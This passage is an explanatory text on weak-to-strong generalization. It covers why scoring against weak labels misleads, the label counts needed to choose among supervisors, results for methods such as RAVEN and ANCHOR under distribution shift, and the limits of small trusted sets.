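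Scoring students against weak labels is a poor substitute for scoring them against the correct answers. In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 84%. Exactly one of them is right on each of the other 16%, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 86%. If the ceiling is 86%, PGR could be anywhere from −1 to 1. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get the highest score against the weak labels but a PGR of 0.

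### Two worlds that look the same

The two worlds that Li and Cai construct, which differ only in the truth, also show that unlimited unlabelled data can leave open which supervisor a student should learn from. Their example is abstract, but a problem of scoring essays has the same structure. Suppose that L is 1 for a long essay and −1 for a short one, V is 1 for formal vocabulary and −1 for informal, and P is 1 for the first person and −1 for the third. The three are independent and each value is equally common. Two supervisors give these scores, measured from the average:

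- supervisor 1: 2L + V + P
- supervisor 2: −2L + V − P

The student can represent length (L) and vocabulary (V) but not grammatical person (P), so it learns 2L + V from supervisor 1 and −2L + V from supervisor 2. The true score is L/2 + P in world A and −L/2 − P in world B.

In world A, supervisor 1 is wrong by (2L + V + P) − (L/2 + P) = 1.5L + V, which has a mean square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student also omits P, so the student's mean squared error is 4.25. The other errors are calculated the same way.

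| | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of an even mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2 | 2 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 1 | 1 |

Supervisor 1 is the better teacher in world A and supervisor 2 is the better one in world B, so without correct labels, no rule for choosing between them is right in both worlds. Checking whether a student beats its supervisor doesn't show which supervisor teaches better either. In world A, supervisor 1 produces the more accurate student, even though that student falls short of its supervisor by 1 while supervisor 2's student beats its supervisor by 3.

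Mixing the labels reduces the damage. If supervisor 1 has a share w of the mixture, the student learns (4w − 2)L + V. The best share is 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. An even split has an error 0.25 higher than the best mixture in either world, and no rule can guarantee a smaller increase in both worlds without using correct labels. The increase is small here compared with the even split's wide advantage over either supervisor alone. But the student trained on the even split has an error of 2.25, the same as the mixed labels, so PGR measured from the mixture is 0.

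Outside knowledge can settle part of the question. Let ρ be an upper limit on the size (root mean square) of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The student's gain over supervisor 1 then lies between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. In the example, ρ is 1, so the gain lies between −1 and 3, and the two worlds sit at the ends of that range. A developer who knew that ρ was below 0.5 could be sure of a gain without any correct labels. The developer still could not tell which supervisor to choose, because that depends on how length affects the true score. The student can represent length, so ρ does not limit that effect.

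### How many correct labels settle the choice

If worlds A and B are the only possibilities, one exact score is enough. A long essay in the first person deserves 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B. In practice correct labels are noisy and many worlds are possible. For n correct labels on randomly drawn examples, Li and Cai give a method of choosing the mixture whose expected excess error, compared with the best mixture, is at most:

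v × d / n

Here v is the largest mean square that a correct label can have for any one input, and d is the number of independent ways in which the candidate students differ. d is at most the number of supervisors minus one, so with two supervisors it is 1. If the correct essay scores have noise with a variance of 1, v is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The limit is then 0.25 with 13 correct scores, which equals the loss from an even split, and 0.01 with 325.

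The formula does not include the number of features in the student, because the correct labels are needed only to locate the truth along the few directions in which the candidate students differ. This takes far fewer labels than learning the whole task. Li and Cai also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Whether training on the weak labels helped at all is a separate question, and the number of labels needed to answer it depends mainly on the size of the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many labels. Testing many supervisors at once takes few extra labels if they are copies of one another. In simulations with a 10% chance of any mistake, the number of labels needed stayed at about 100 to 110 as the number of identical supervisors rose from 2 to 256, but it rose from 175 to 749 when the supervisors were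 independent.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example, the student was right in 11 of its 16 disagreements with the supervisor. Questions on which the two agree don't help determine which is more accurate, so a developer needs correct labels only for the disagreements. Labelling about 45 disagreements would give a roughly 80% chance of showing, at the usual 0.05 significance level, that the student is more accurate. With randomly chosen questions, the same chance would require about 280 labels.

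Beyond a certain number, correct labels are more useful for training the strong model directly. For normally distributed data, Li and Cai estimate that choosing among weak supervisors loses its advantage at about:

n = noise variance × (D − d) / r

D is the effective number of features that the truth depends on, and r is how far the best mixture's student falls short of the best rule the student can represent. If D is 500 and d, r and the noise variance are all 1, the turning point is about 500 labels. These results apply to squared error and to students that are linear in their labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data. The results are a guide to what determines the number of labels, but a language model could need many more or fewer.

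### Correct labels from a different source

Developers often have correct labels for some questions but not for the ones that matter to them. The labelled questions may be easier, older or from different users. Whether a choice made using the labelled questions also holds for the others is therefore as important as the number of labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests supervisors that label unfamiliar data. In its image experiments, AlexNet supervisors learned from one set of camera locations, hospitals or time periods, then labelled pictures from another set for a student built on a DINO model. The table shows PGR on the new data and on an ImageNet test with no such shift. RAVEN, the method described earlier that learns how to weight its supervisors, uses three here.

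| Data | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Satellite images, new period | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Bootstrapping did worse than naive training on ImageNet but better on all three shifted datasets, so a developer who compared the methods on ImageNet would have rejected it. The PGRs are low partly because the ceiling model was trained on correct labels for the new data, which made the ceiling hard to reach. On the wildlife photographs, the supervisor scored 43.8%, RAVEN's student 52.8% and the ceiling model 94.8%. RAVEN's 55% improvement on the best competing method, reported earlier, is a rise in average PGR from 0.10 to 0.16.

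Results on text were better but uneven. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, RAVEN raised PGR from 0.11 to 0.75 for one pair of models and from 0.30 to 0.86 for another, although the supervisor and the ceiling were only about four points apart. When supervisors that had been trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones, PGR for a 70-billion-parameter student was 0.18 with naive training and 0.19 with RAVEN. When supervisors that had learned to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, RAVEN raised PGR from 0.22 to 0.59.

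RAVEN usually finds the most accurate supervisor without using correct labels. This seems to conflict with Li and Cai's proof, but the RAVEN paper's analysis makes the extra assumption that the supervisors' pooled predictions mostly match those of the best supervisor, and that the best supervisor is more confident. This rules out cases in which most supervisors share a mistake that the best one avoids. RAVEN does sometimes pick the wrong supervisor. On the wildlife and tissue data, it did so mostly when the supervisors' accuracies were further apart, which is when a wrong choice does the most harm.

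Students trained only on the best supervisor, which the experimenters identified with correct labels, had an average PGR of 0.15 on the three shifted image datasets. Using a few correct labels to choose a supervisor would therefore have closed little of the gap on those datasets, even if the choice had been perfect.

### Reward models under a shift in preferences

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* examines a subtler change, in which the task has the same name but the underlying preferences differ. It uses three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic's, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). In each run, the supervisor learns from correct labels on half of one dataset and labels the other half for the student. The student is then tested on that dataset and the other two in the same category. The model pairs are Llama 1B with Llama 8B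 and Qwen 1.7B with Qwen 8B.

The datasets differ in reply length and in who judged the replies, as well as in their questions. A preferred reply averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. People judged the replies in both of these datasets, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback.

The paper compares naive training and the confidence loss with two other methods. In SEAM, the strong model writes explanations that help the weak model choose each label. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the naive loss:

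loss = weak-label loss + λ × average squared change in the student's final-layer features

The change is measured against a frozen copy of the pre-trained student, and the average covers the tokens of both replies. The penalty is meant to preserve general features that training on one dataset's preferences might otherwise overwrite. The table shows how many points less accurate each method's students were than strong models trained on correct labels.

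| Method | Own dataset | Other datasets, ceiling trained on the test dataset | Other datasets, ceiling trained on the student's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

ANCHOR removed most of the loss due to weak labels, and a linear probe trained on correct preferences also worked better on the student's features. ANCHOR improved transfer to Anthropic's helpfulness data more than stopping early, lowering the LoRA rank or penalising weight changes did, at least on the one Llama student used to test all four methods. Penalising weight changes worked better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback.

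Weak labels were not the main reason ANCHOR failed with the Qwen student that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data. That student scored 56.8%, but a strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 58.4%, so correcting the labels would still have left the student below its supervisor's 59.4%.

The accuracy figures also show whether the method that does better on a student's training dataset does better on other data. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, naive training beat the confidence loss by 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 but lost by 6.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same method did better on both datasets in 7 of the 12 such transfers in the helpfulness experiments, barely more often than chance would predict. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but a developer would have little reason to trust a method chosen by its accuracy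 on the training dataset.

Other settings carried over better. The paper chose ANCHOR's λ on HelpSteer3 with the Llama models and kept it for every other dataset and for Qwen. In later checks on two Qwen students, that value was again best or tied for best among the three values tried.

### Does this make the gap intrinsic?

A student can reach its ceiling even if no one can prove it. GPT-4 would have learned just as much from the weak labels in Burns and colleagues' experiments if the held-out tests had had no correct answers. When developers fix a method in advance, correct labels on the new task are used only to measure the result. Success is hard to certify without those labels, but this difficulty is not evidence either way about whether a gap remains.

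In the two essay worlds, by contrast, the right decision depends on which world is the real one, so any rule made without correct labels falls short in at least one of them, whether or not anyone measures the shortfall. How far this applies to language models depends on whether pre-training leaves both worlds plausible. For school mathematics it probably does not, since few coherent sets of answers would make wrong solutions right. Preferences are often still ambiguous after pre-training, because the ratings could have come from people who like long, detailed replies or from people who like short ones, and unlabelled conversations do not show whose taste the model should follow. The gap is then intrinsic until someone supplies that information, which may take only a few labels.

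Developers can expose some bad students without ground truth by checking for properties that any correct student should have. Burns and colleagues list three: the student should be able to disagree with wrong weak labels, the concept it has learned should be natural to the model, and its answers should be consistent. If a student gives contradictory answers to 10% of pairs made up of a question and its negation, one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 5% of its answers across all the pairs are wrong. But consistency doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because a student can be consistently wrong. In the essay example, the students are identical in both worlds, so every check on their outputs gives the same result in both. Burns and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without labels.

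A small trusted set avoids this problem because it contains information about the truth, but it has limits. Random sampling can miss rare cases. If one question in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Developers who reuse the set to compare many methods will overfit to it, as Anthropic's agents could with their scored submissions. With only a few dozen labels, developers may be able to tell that a student beats its supervisor but not how much of the gap remains, because measuring the ceiling takes enough correct labels to train a strong model.

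The most serious limit is that the set can contain only questions people are able to answer, while weak supervision is meant to go beyond those. Developers can imitate that step by choosing a method on easy questions and then testing it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. The poor agreement between preference datasets is a reason to repeat this test on several kinds of data. Even if the method succeeded each time, developers would still be extrapolating from the hardest questions people can mark to those they cannot.
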